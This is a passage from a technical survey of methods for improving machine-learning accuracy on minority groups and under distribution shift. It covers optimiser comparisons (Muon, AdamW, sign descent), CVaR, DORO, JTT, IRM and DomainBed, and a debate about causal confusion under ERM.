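A step size of 0.01 has a different effect under each rule, so only comparisons within a column are informative. Gradient descent takes almost twice as long to learn the rarest class as the most common one. Spectral descent learns all three classes at the same speed and finishes learning the rarest first because that class has the lowest final strength.

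Both rules end at the same final strengths, so spectral descent has an advantage only if training stops early. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that with early stopping it has a lower loss on the worst class, and that normalised gradient descent does not eliminate this difference. In deeper linear networks, spectral descent learns every class faster, and the classes finish closer together.

With cross-entropy, the optimisers no longer approach the same solution. Each approaches a max-margin solution, but the margin is defined differently for each. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a linear model on 100 examples from 20 classes, with class frequencies so unequal that the rarest class would have only one or two examples on average. When stopped early, spectral descent had higher test accuracy on the worst class than normalised gradient descent or sign descent had at any point in training.

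They also trained a small network on coloured digits where the colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. The strongest directions in the data corresponded to colour and weaker ones to the digit's shape. With Muon, test accuracy rose early in training on digits with either the usual or the opposite colour. Normalised gradient descent and sign descent, both with momentum, took much longer to improve on the opposite-colour digits. This is their most relevant experiment to Waterbirds, because the minority breaks a spurious correlation and isn't just a rare class.

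Sign descent's slow progress shows that equalising the sizes of individual entries was not enough. The second row of the matrix example suggests why. Colour and shape affect many of the same weights, so the sign of each entry may mostly reflect colour.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon also had an advantage over Adam in language modelling. Muon was better at learning links between two items, such as a person and a birthplace, when those links rarely occurred in the training text. The result fits the spectral explanation, but recalling a rare fact is a different task from classifying a bird on an unusual background.

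### Adam and richer features

*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) argues that Adam and SGD can learn different rules, so training longer with SGD might not give the same result as Adam. It proves this for a network with one hidden layer on data made of several normally distributed clusters. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary with an unnecessarily small margin, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible. In the paper's experiments, networks trained with Adam used a richer set of features and were more robust to spurious features and to certain distribution shifts.

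A linear example shows how an update rule can change which features a model uses. Let every training example with label 1 have a core value of 1 and a spurious value of 3, with the signs reversed for label −1. Every gradient then has entries in the ratio 1 to 3, so gradient descent gives the spurious feature three times the weight of the core feature. Sign descent gives them equal weights. For a new example with label 1, a core value of 1 and a spurious value of −0.5, the outputs are in proportion to:

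$$\text{gradient: } 1 \times 1 + 3 \times (-0.5) = -0.5 \qquad \text{sign: } 1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-0.5) = 0.5$$

Only sign descent gets this example right. But if the spurious value were −3, both would get it wrong. If the core feature had been stronger in training, with a value of 3 against the spurious feature's 1, sign descent would have relied *more* on the spurious feature than gradient descent would. A richer set of features therefore helps the minority when the core feature is the weaker signal, as shape is in the coloured digits. *The Rich and the Simple* also points out that a preference for simple rules can work better on data from the training distribution.

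Changing the optimiser does not always produce the richer rule, as the experiment with two crescents in *Gradient Starvation* showed.

### The minority aware zone

All of these analyses assume particular data or a particular model. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, look for a comparison that holds for almost any smooth loss and doesn't require knowing who the minority is. Like Bachoc and colleagues, they split the average loss into a majority part L₁ and a minority part L₀, but they allow every split in which the minority's gradient is small enough:

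$$\|\nabla L_0(\theta)\| \le \psi\,(\|\theta\| + D)$$

The number ψ measures the minority's strength. It is roughly the minority's share of the data multiplied by how quickly the gradients of its examples can change. D is a positive constant that keeps the limit above zero when the parameters are zero.

At the start of training, the overall gradient is usually large. No minority within the limit can then outweigh it, and each update lowers the majority's loss under every permitted split. The "minority aware zone" begins where this stops being true. Inside it, the update lowers the loss of at least one permitted minority while raising the loss of the corresponding majority. For gradient descent, the zone consists of the points where the gradient is not zero and:

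$$\|\nabla L(\theta)\| < \psi\,(\|\theta\| + D)$$

For sign descent, the left side becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, divided by √s, where s is the number of non-zero entries. If the gradient is (0.95, 0.05), gradient descent is in the zone when the right side exceeds 0.95, and sign descent is in the zone when it exceeds 0.71. Sign descent has the larger zone because its update weights small and large entries equally.

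The bounds on the time needed to reach the zone follow from how fast each method lowers the loss:

1. Before gradient descent enters the zone, its gradient has a length of at least ψD. With very small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length, so at least ψ²D². The loss can't fall by more than its initial distance from the minimum, L(θ₀) − L*, and dividing this distance by the rate gives the maximum time.
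2. Under sign descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute entries, which is at least ψD√s before entry. The rate contains ψ only once because sign descent doesn't slow down as the gradient shrinks. Spectral descent has the same bound with the rank of the gradient matrix in place of s.
3. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which makes the gradient shrink exponentially. The time it takes to fall to ψD therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/ψ.

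$$t_{\text{gradient}} \le \frac{L(\theta_0) - L^*}{\psi^2 D^2}, \qquad t_{\text{sign}} \le \frac{L(\theta_0) - L^*}{\psi D \sqrt{s}}, \qquad t_{\text{Newton}} \le \log\frac{\|\nabla L(\theta_0)\|}{\psi D}$$

Setting every quantity except ψ to 1 gives these maximum times:

| Minority strength ψ | Gradient descent | Sign or spectral descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 2.3 |
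| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 |

Lezane and colleagues conclude that engineers who suspect a hidden minority group should prefer methods such as AdamW or Muon over SGD. Newton's method serves only as a reference because it is impractical for large networks.

### How much the bounds can settle

The table's upper bounds limit how long each method can take in the worst case, but they don't give a minimum time for any method. Lezane and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't prove that sign descent always enters the zone before gradient descent. They construct losses for which the bounds are nearly exact, up to a constant factor, but many problems are much easier. In the quadratic example with one shared parameter, gradient descent needed only about 230 more steps when the minority was ten times weaker, rather than a hundred times as many.

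The change from 1/ψ² to 1/ψ also has little to do with balancing the groups. The theorem that gives it covers any method that moves at a constant speed, including normalised gradient descent, which follows the same path as gradient descent. Vasudeva and colleagues found that normalised gradient descent still lagged behind spectral descent on rare classes. A better bound can therefore reflect faster movement along a path that favours the majority as much as gradient descent's does.

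Speed is hard to compare between optimisers because their usual learning rates differ. Time in the theory is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Lezane and colleagues argue that the resulting mismatch is limited, but by their count typical learning rates differ by a factor of about 20 for image networks, 500 for tabular data and 700 for language models, which is enough to matter. In their classification experiments, the learning rate was 0.05 for SGD and 0.001 for AdamW. At these rates, the times of 10,000 and 100 in the table correspond to 200,000 and 100,000 steps, so a hundredfold advantage in time is a twofold advantage in steps.

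The factor √s would increase the advantage again in a large network, where millions of gradient entries may be non-zero. But part of that gain comes from taking longer steps, since sign descent moves a distance of η√s when it changes s parameters by η each.

Entering the zone also doesn't guarantee that the model learns about the minority that matters. The definition requires only that *some* permitted minority benefits, and that minority need not be a real group in the data. The training path can also leave the zone later.

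Lezane and colleagues measured entry times directly in linear regression on two datasets, one about superconductors and one about the release years of songs. The minority consisted of 3 to 20 unusual examples. With d dimensions, the bounds suggest that the ratio of gradient descent's time to sign descent's should grow like √d/ψ. They found:

$$\text{superconductors: } \frac{d^{0.65}}{\psi^{0.90}} \qquad\qquad \text{songs: } \frac{d^{0.51}}{\psi^{0.37}}$$

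They describe this as close agreement, which is fair for the effect of the dimension but not for the effect of the minority's strength in the song data. Making the minority ten times weaker should make the ratio ten times larger, but the ratio became about 8 times larger for superconductors and 2.3 times larger for songs. In both datasets, gradient descent fell further behind as the minority weakened, though not always as quickly as the bounds suggest.

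### Faster learning or more balanced learning

Nobody can compute ψ or the entry time in deep networks, so Lezane and colleagues compared accuracies during training. On the Covertype dataset, the task was to tell lodgepole pine forest from all other types, using 54 variables such as elevation. The two labels were about equally common, but aspen forest, one of the types labelled "other", made up only 1.6% of the data. On CIFAR-10, they repeated the experiment of Bachoc and colleagues with cars as the minority.

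The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over training for Covertype and over the first 30 iterations for CIFAR-10. The last column is the minority's error rate divided by the majority's.

| Dataset and optimiser | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype, SGD | 51.40 | 88.25 | 4.1 |
| Covertype, AdamW | 63.93 | 90.99 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 86.04 | 92.92 | 2.0 |
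| CIFAR-10, AdamW | 91.82 | 95.45 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Muon | 96.48 | 98.39 | 2.2 |

On Covertype, AdamW raised the minority's accuracy by 12.5 points and the majority's by 2.7, but it cut their error rates by similar proportions, 26% and 23%. The minority therefore remained about four times as likely to be misclassified. Lezane and colleagues read the accuracy gains as a much greater advantage for the minority. This is true in absolute terms, and an engineer may well care most about the number of mistakes on aspen forest. On CIFAR-10, Muon had the highest accuracies and also the highest ratio of minority to majority error. One would expect these figures if the better optimisers mainly learned everything faster.

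On CIFAR-10, both groups exceeded 99% accuracy after iteration 40 with every optimiser, so the difference there was temporary. The researchers switched off momentum to stay close to the theory. SGD normally uses it, and restoring it or changing the learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

In an earlier paper, Bachoc and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the new one, replaced SGD with AdamW on CIFAR-10. AdamW often reached the overall accuracy threshold sooner, but the minority still lagged and needed a comparable *relative* increase in training. This finding and the new paper's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose SGD reaches 90% overall accuracy after 20 passes through the data and 90% on the minority after 60, while AdamW takes 10 and 30. The relative delay is 200% for both, but AdamW will probably have the higher minority accuracy averaged over the first 30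 passes.

The language experiment is harder to explain by speed alone. Lezane and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 from random weights on Wikipedia text, using AdamW, Muon and SGD in turn, and tracked the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments that the model predicts). The loss on the other tokens fell steadily with all three optimisers. On the rare tokens, the loss rose at first and then fell with AdamW and Muon, but with SGD it kept rising throughout the 2,000 steps.

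An initial rise is not surprising, since a model that learns which tokens are common must give the rest a lower probability. The difference is that AdamW and Muon then began to learn when the rare tokens occur. By step 2,000, the model trained with Muon had a lower loss on rare tokens than a fully trained GPT-2 of the same size, though its loss on common tokens was higher. This looks like a real change in the balance between the groups, but the researchers suggest that further training could reverse it.

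### Accuracy on held-out minority examples

A network can memorise a minority group's training examples, so the held-out results of Vasudeva and colleagues are more informative than these training curves. Besides the coloured digits, they trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with some classes 20 times as common as others. Muon, normalised gradient descent and sign descent with momentum had similar test accuracy on the common classes. On the rare classes, Muon did better than the other two, particularly early in training.

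The advantage therefore did not come only from memorising rare examples faster. But it was largest early in training, as the linear theory predicts, so an engineer could gain a lot from Muon if they stop training as soon as overall accuracy levels off, and less if they train for much longer.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to pretrained networks. Muon's advantage on the coloured digits came from learning a weak pattern sooner. On Waterbirds, the pretrained features are already good enough, so learning weak patterns sooner may help less.

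## Groups that are unlabelled or absent from the training data

An engineer can switch to Muon without knowing anything about the groups in the data, but group DRO, equal group sampling and last-layer retraining all need examples labelled by group. Without those labels, the training procedure lacks information these methods depend on, and it lacks even more when the model is used on a group with no training examples.

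### Minimising the loss of the worst examples

Suppose an engineer suspects that a model does badly on some group that makes up at least 5% of the data, but doesn't know which group. A cautious approach is to minimise the average loss of whichever 5% of training examples currently have the highest losses. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a fraction α and n examples with losses ℓ_i, it is:

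$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell_i(\theta) \quad \text{with } 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \;\; \sum_i q_i = 1$$

With 1,000 examples and α = 5%, no example can have a weight above 1/50, so the weighted loss is highest when the 50 examples with the highest losses have equal weight. No group of 50 or more examples can have a higher average loss than those 50, so a low CVaR guarantees a low average training loss for every such group.

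The guarantee can be very loose, as the earlier choice between two rules shows. Rule S errs on 2% of the majority and 90% of a 5% minority, and rule C errs on 8% of each. With α = 5%, CVaR is 100% for both rules, because each errs on more than 5% of all examples, although C's worst-group error is only 8%. With α = 10%, CVaR is 64% for S and 80% for C, so it favours S, as the plain average does. When every mistake has the same loss, CVaR depends on how many mistakes a rule makes and not on which group they fall in. It can favour C only if the loss grows with the confidence of a mistake and S's mistakes are sufficiently more confident than C's.

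### Mislabelled examples and DORO

Examples can also have high losses because their labels are wrong. Suppose 2% of the training labels are wrong and a classifier has learned the right rule for every group. Its highest losses are on the mislabelled examples, which make up 40% of the worst 5% of examples. Under ERM they would have 2% of the total weight. Minimising CVaR therefore pushes the classifier away from the right rule and towards the wrong labels.

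Before their proof about reweighting, Zhai, Dan and colleagues tested this in *DORO* (2021) on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Training on CVaR gave lower and much less stable accuracy than ERM. The training loss still fell steadily, so a failure to minimise the objective can't explain the poor accuracy. They then repeatedly removed the 200 examples with the highest ERM loss and retrained, until 1,000 of the 5,049 examples were gone. On the remaining data, CVaR training was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM became slightly worse and CVaR training much worse.

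The second half of this experiment is more convincing because flipping labels at random adds only errors. Removing the hardest fifth of a dataset may remove minority examples along with the errors, as the researchers more or less concede.

Their fix, DORO, discards a small fraction ε of the examples before computing CVaR. In a batch of 1,000 with ε = 1% and α = 10%, it discards the 10 examples with the highest losses and trains on the 99 with the next-highest losses. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. CelebA has 16 overlapping groups here, so its figures are not comparable with earlier ones.

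| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

DORO outperformed CVaR on all three datasets, though only slightly on COMPAS. It relies on mislabelled examples having the highest losses and minority examples the next highest, but nothing guarantees that order. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so a filter that discards 1% could in principle remove the whole group. On CelebA, DORO worked best with α at 25%, which is about thirty times the smallest group's share and far from the value that the theory suggests.

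The theoretical guarantee is weak for groups that small. Zhai and colleagues prove that, if the root mean square of the loss is at most σ, then:

$$\text{worst-group loss} \;\le\; \max\left\{ 3\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}, \;\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}} \right\}$$

Here CVaR_{α,ε} is the value after discarding. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the second term is 1.2 for a group with a 25% share and about 38 for a group with a 0.8% share. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even to estimate the mean of contaminated data, because its filter is a heuristic.

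### Upweighting a first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, look for the minority among the mistakes of a first model. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train a network by ERM, stop early, and collect the training examples that it misclassifies. Call this error set E.
2. Train a second network with the loss of those examples multiplied by a constant λ:

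$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta)$$

The first stage must end before the network fits every example, because E would otherwise be empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, but stopping much earlier or later did not.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives a formula for how many minority examples such an error set should contain. Suppose that the spurious attribute matches the label in a share ρ of examples, and that the first network's predictions follow the attribute except in a share ε of cases. Then:

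$$\text{minority share of errors} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 95% and ε = 2%, this is 72%, compared with 5% of the training set.

The actual share on Waterbirds was lower. Liu and colleagues' figures imply an error set of about 257 images, with 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. The two minority groups made up about 46% of the set. More than half of the images showed waterbirds on water, where following the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network misclassified these images because waterbirds are the rarer class.

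Removing these majority images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to work by roughly rebalancing groups and classes, with little dependence on which individual examples it picks.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
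|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO without using group labels for the training set. It also lowers average accuracy, for example from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

CVaR and JTT both emphasise examples with high losses, but JTT chooses them once and CVaR chooses them again at every step. Under CVaR, minority examples drop out of the worst fraction and lose their extra weight as soon as the model improves on them. On CelebA, CVaR's worst fraction contained only about 13% of the blond men, while JTT's error set contained nearly 95%. When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set after every 10 passes instead of every 50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% rather than 88.6%.

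### What group labels for validation contribute

Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. They also tried choosing by average accuracy, which doesn't. The comparison includes Learning from Failure, a method that trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in per cent:

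| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average / worst group | CelebA, chosen by average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 / 75.9 | 36.1 / 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 / 78.0 | 24.4 / 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 / 86.7 | 40.6 / 81.1 |

Tuning JTT with group labels on the validation set raised its worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. Without those labels, it did about as well as the plain ERM networks of 2019. Choosing settings by average accuracy tended to select weaker penalties and longer training, under which extra weight on some examples loses its effect.

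The benefit of validation labels varies between experiments. When Puli and colleagues compared JTT with margin control, the labels improved JTT by 22 points on CelebA but not at all on Waterbirds.

A few labels may be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with about half as many. But someone has to know which spurious feature to label, and an engineer who doesn't suspect the background can't label even a small validation set for it.

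Newer methods often use the validation data's group labels for more than tuning. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the training data into two halves without group labels, according to how clearly the network separates each example from the other class. It then uses group-labelled validation data to refit the last layer, tune its penalty and choose among saved versions of the network. ProME's average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best competitor with the same access to labels, though most of the competitors' figures come from earlier papers with their own protocols. The phrase "without training-group labels" is accurate for such a method but easy to misread as "without group labels".

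### Detecting minority examples by their fragility

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) describes a method that uses no group labels at any stage. It starts from a network that has already fitted its training data, when high loss no longer identifies the minority. Kumar hypothesises that such a network classifies majority examples by a shared rule and memorises minority examples one by one, which makes its predictions for the minority more fragile.

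The test is to blur each training image and see whether the predicted label changes. On Waterbirds it did so for these shares of each group:

| Group | Training images | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method flagged 462 images, of which 169 belonged to a minority group. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, drawing equally often from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the same procedure with true group labels reached 85.8%. The method achieved 82% of the gain obtained with true labels, although nearly two thirds of the images it flagged were from the majority.

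Those false alarms limited the gains. Only about a third of the flagged landbirds were on water, so that group's share of the draws rose from 4% to about 9%, instead of the 25% that true labels would give. Its accuracy rose by 3 points, compared with 12 points with true labels. About half of the flagged waterbirds were on land, so that group's share of the draws rose from 1% to about 13%, and its accuracy rose by more than 23 points.

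The test may work for a reason other than memorisation. Blurring destroys fine detail but preserves coarse shapes and colours, so it probably removes more information about the bird than about the background. A network that uses both would then rely on the background, so its prediction would change for a waterbird on land but not for one on water. If this explanation is correct, blurring would not help against a spurious feature made of fine detail, such as a small watermark.

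The evidence is also thin, as Kumar acknowledges. It comes from one training run on one dataset, without a test of other blur strengths or a matched comparison with other methods. The result is still interesting compared with JTT's 62.5% without validation labels, and it is close to the 78.7% that Puli and colleagues reported for spectral decoupling, also without validation labels.

### Shifts outside every mixture of training groups

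All these methods are meant to recover groups that are present in the training data. In a domain shift, such as the move to a new hospital, the training data doesn't include the new group, so they can't recover it. Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups, so the loss on the new group can be far higher than on any training group.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with photographs of cows. In one country 80% of cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. Mixing the two sets can only produce shares between 80% and 90%, so no choice of group weights prepares a classifier for a third country where only 10% of cows stand on pasture.

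Negative weights would allow extrapolation. Counting the first country 8 times and the second −7 times gives 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. This is the idea behind risk extrapolation (REx), which *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) contrasts with the interpolation of group DRO:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda} \; \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(\theta) \quad \text{with } \sum_e \lambda_e = 1, \;\; \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}$$

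R_e is the average loss in environment e, a source of data such as a country or a hospital. Suppose that λ_min is −1 and the losses in two environments are 0.1 and 0.3. The worst weights, −1 and 2, give a weighted sum of 0.5. If both losses were 0.3, any allowed weights would give 0.3. Under REx, a model that does equally well everywhere can therefore rank above one that does better in one environment. In practice, researchers penalise the variance of the losses instead.

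Extrapolation covers only the kinds of change that separate the training environments. Data from two countries that differ in how often cows stand on grass give no information about how a classifier will handle snow.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues look for a relationship with the label that is the same in every environment. Their first example has a target Y, one input X₁ that helps cause it, and another input X₂ that is an effect of it:

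$$X_1 \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

N(0, σ²) is normally distributed noise with variance σ². The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. In both, X₂ predicts Y much more accurately than X₁ does. The table gives the mean squared error of three linear rules. In the new environment, σ² is 10 and X₂ is unrelated noise with the same variance as before.

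| Rule | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | Error, σ² = 10 | Error, σ² = 20 | Error, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error (ERM) | 0.06 and 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 37 |
| Lowest worst-environment error | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 38 |
| X₁ alone | 1 and 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Minimising the error in the worst training environment gives almost the same rule as ERM, but does slightly worse than ERM in the new environment. The misleading input helps prediction in both training environments, so no positive weighting of the two would remove it from the rule.

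Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a representation Φ, which computes features, and a classifier w on top. It requires a Φ for which the same w is optimal in every environment. Since checking this directly is very expensive, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at 1 and penalise any environment where rescaling the output would help:

$$\min_\Phi \; \sum_e R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w} R_e(w\,\Phi) \big|_{w=1} \right\|^2$$

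For the ERM rule in the table, this gradient is 0.59 when σ² is 10 and −0.59 when σ² is 20, so smaller outputs would reduce the error in the first environment and larger outputs would reduce it in the second. For the invariant rule, which uses only X₁, the gradient is zero in both. Always predicting zero also avoids the penalty, but its errors are 20 and 40. The invariant rule has far higher training errors than the ERM rule, so it achieves a lower objective value only when λ exceeds about 41. Someone tuning λ on ordinary validation data from the two training environments would never choose a value that large.

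IRM needs to know which environment each example came from, and the spurious relationship has to differ between environments. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main theorem behind IRM's guarantee for new environments covers only a linear representation with a linear classifier, and requires sufficiently diverse training environments and certain conditions on how the data arise. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version, which uses a gradient penalty, can miss the invariance even in simple problems, and can then do worse than ERM.

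### Tuned ERM against specialised methods

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such methods help in practice. Both researchers had also worked on the original IRM paper. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. They trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the one left out. They compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM, group DRO and several that make the features of different domains statistically similar. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

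They found that carefully implemented ERM was as good as the best specialised methods. It also beat the best earlier results on four common datasets, by average accuracy over the domains left out:

| Dataset | Best earlier result (%) | Tuned ERM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 67.5 |

This table alone would be weak evidence, because the ERM networks for the last three datasets were ResNet50s, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet18. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer, since every method had the same architecture and tuning budget.

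However, most of these datasets pose a different problem from the one that IRM addresses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all but one of them, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to labels, as when a dog appears in a sketch instead of a photo. The exception is Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, where that relationship depends on the domain. The result shows that specialised methods help little when the style of the images changes, but it is weaker evidence about spurious correlations that reverse.

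*ERM++* (2023) reports that further tuning put the ERM baseline ahead of all recent methods on DomainBed. The tuning included choosing how long to train and how to preserve what the network learned in pretraining, so the gains came from training decisions even though the objective was still the average loss.

Tuning a method for an unseen domain is hard because nobody has validation data from that domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. The simplest rule is to pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed that this rule can systematically miss the models that perform best out of distribution.

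Teney and colleagues used tissue slides from several hospitals and retrained the last layers of ten networks for 1 to 10 passes through the data. For a given network, more passes usually raised accuracy on the training hospitals and lowered it on a new hospital. They found similar trade-offs on four of five other datasets. Earlier studies had reported that the two accuracies rise together or are unrelated. Teney and colleagues could reproduce the unrelated pattern by keeping only the models trained for 10 passes and plotting all ten networks together, which hid the trade-off within each network.

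This also qualifies the DomainBed result. If researchers choose every method's settings by accuracy on the training domains, a method that gives up some of that accuracy for robustness will tend to look no better than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing settings by accuracy on the test domain, but they compared only fully trained networks, and much of the trade-off Teney and colleagues observed appears between earlier and later stages of training.

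### Causal confusion as a limit on scaling

Some AI safety researchers have argued that ERM has a flaw which larger models and datasets won't remove. A model is causally confused if it mistakes which parts of the world cause which others. The argument concerns models that learn to predict from a fixed dataset, as language models do in pretraining, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The data depend on factors that the model doesn't observe, so the relationship between input and label varies from place to place.
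2. ERM learns the average relationship over the places in the training data.
3. The model then fails in places where the relationship is different.
4. People will use such models to choose actions, and those actions create situations unlike the training data.

Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy days, and the model sees their clothes but not the weather. The right prediction for someone in shorts is 74% in a town where 90% of the days with shorts are sunny, and 50% in a town where half of them are. Training on equal amounts of data from both towns gives 62%, which is wrong in each. More data from the same towns would only make the estimate of 62% more precise.

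The fourth step is worse because even a perfect prediction can lead to a bad decision. A model that predicts ice cream purchases from whether people wear shorts might lead someone to hand out shorts to raise sales. People wearing those shorts on a cloudy day would be unlike almost everyone in the training data.

The claim that diverse data can't solve the problem holds for the two towns only if the input doesn't reveal the town. If a photograph shows a street sign, or a text mentions a place, ERM can learn 74% for one town and 50% for the other with no extra labels. Large text collections contain many such clues, so diversity should help more there than with cropped photographs. Diverse data can still fail for a new town, where the model would have to infer the weather itself. Critics of the claim note that neural networks can infer such hidden factors. Supporters answer that without labels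 for the places, or data from real interventions, there is no way to tell whether a model has inferred the right ones.

In the Waterbirds experiments, networks that fit every training image still relied on the background, although the bird was visible in all of them. Causal confusion therefore doesn't require an unobserved factor, and a perfect fit doesn't rule it out. This is evidence against the argument's other implication, that a model with zero training loss might have found the true causal relationships.

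The most substantial objection is that text describes causes as well as correlations. People learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments, and a language model could do the same. The supporters accept that a model may learn to discuss causation correctly, but doubt that it will apply this knowledge reliably when it makes other predictions. Both sides cited GPT-3, an early large language model that had done well on mathematical word problems. One side saw robust reasoning in these results, while the other saw success on a particular kind of problem.

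A related objection is that one causal explanation can replace many separate correlations, so a model that compresses more data should come to rely on the causal explanation instead. This is plausible but speculative. In the small classifiers where researchers have worked out which features gradient descent selects, training often leads them to rely on the larger or more common feature, whether or not it is causal.

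Both sides agree that fine-tuning matters a lot. If pretraining has produced adequate features, a small amount of the right data could correct how the model uses them, as last-layer retraining does on Waterbirds with data in which the background doesn't predict the label. But further ERM training on ordinary data from a new place might just replace the old spurious correlations with ones specific to that place.

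Later results partly support each side. Yazdan Parast and colleagues found that pretraining CLIP on a huge collection of images did not remove the failure on Waterbirds, but that the features contained much of the information needed to reduce it. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning to language model training, so a model's own outputs affect the data it learns from. This weakens the premise of a fixed dataset, at least for the tasks they train on, and the abilities of current systems are therefore not a direct test of what static prediction alone can achieve.

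### Failing with counterexamples and failing without them

A commenter, kylrth, objected that the argument starts with the harder problem, because ERM can't even avoid spurious correlations that have counterexamples in the training data. kylrth considered Waterbirds a good dataset for studying why. A supporter of the argument replied that more data and computing power could probably solve most problems of that kind, but not the problem of new places.

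kylrth's claim is right about what often happens, but "can't" overstates it. Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM networks did almost as well on the worst group of Waterbirds as networks trained with group DRO, and networks trained with ERM learn the core feature once the minority is large enough. The supporter's reply is also too optimistic if "more data" means more of the same mixture. A dataset a hundred times larger would have 5,600 waterbirds on land, which should make them harder to memorise. But they would still be 1.2% of the data, so if a model couldn't fit all the groups well, minimising average loss would favour the larger groups as much as before.

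The two kinds of failure need different remedies. The 240 counterexamples in the Waterbirds training set are evidence that the background is unreliable, and reweighting, subsampling or a different loss can make that evidence count for more. Without those images, the bird and the background would predict every label equally well. Nothing in the dataset would show which of them the label refers to, and reweighting could not help, because an empty group contributes nothing to the loss. A network trained on the remaining images might still use the bird, because of its pretraining or because the bird is easier to learn, but it would not have learned from the labels to use the bird rather than the background.

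## Majority and minority preferences in language model training

In Waterbirds, every photograph has one right label, whichever group it belongs to. Developers of language models also minimise average losses, but some of their data consists of people's opinions about which of two answers is better. The groups in this data are groups of people, who may want different answers to the same question without any of them being wrong.

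### One reward model for everyone

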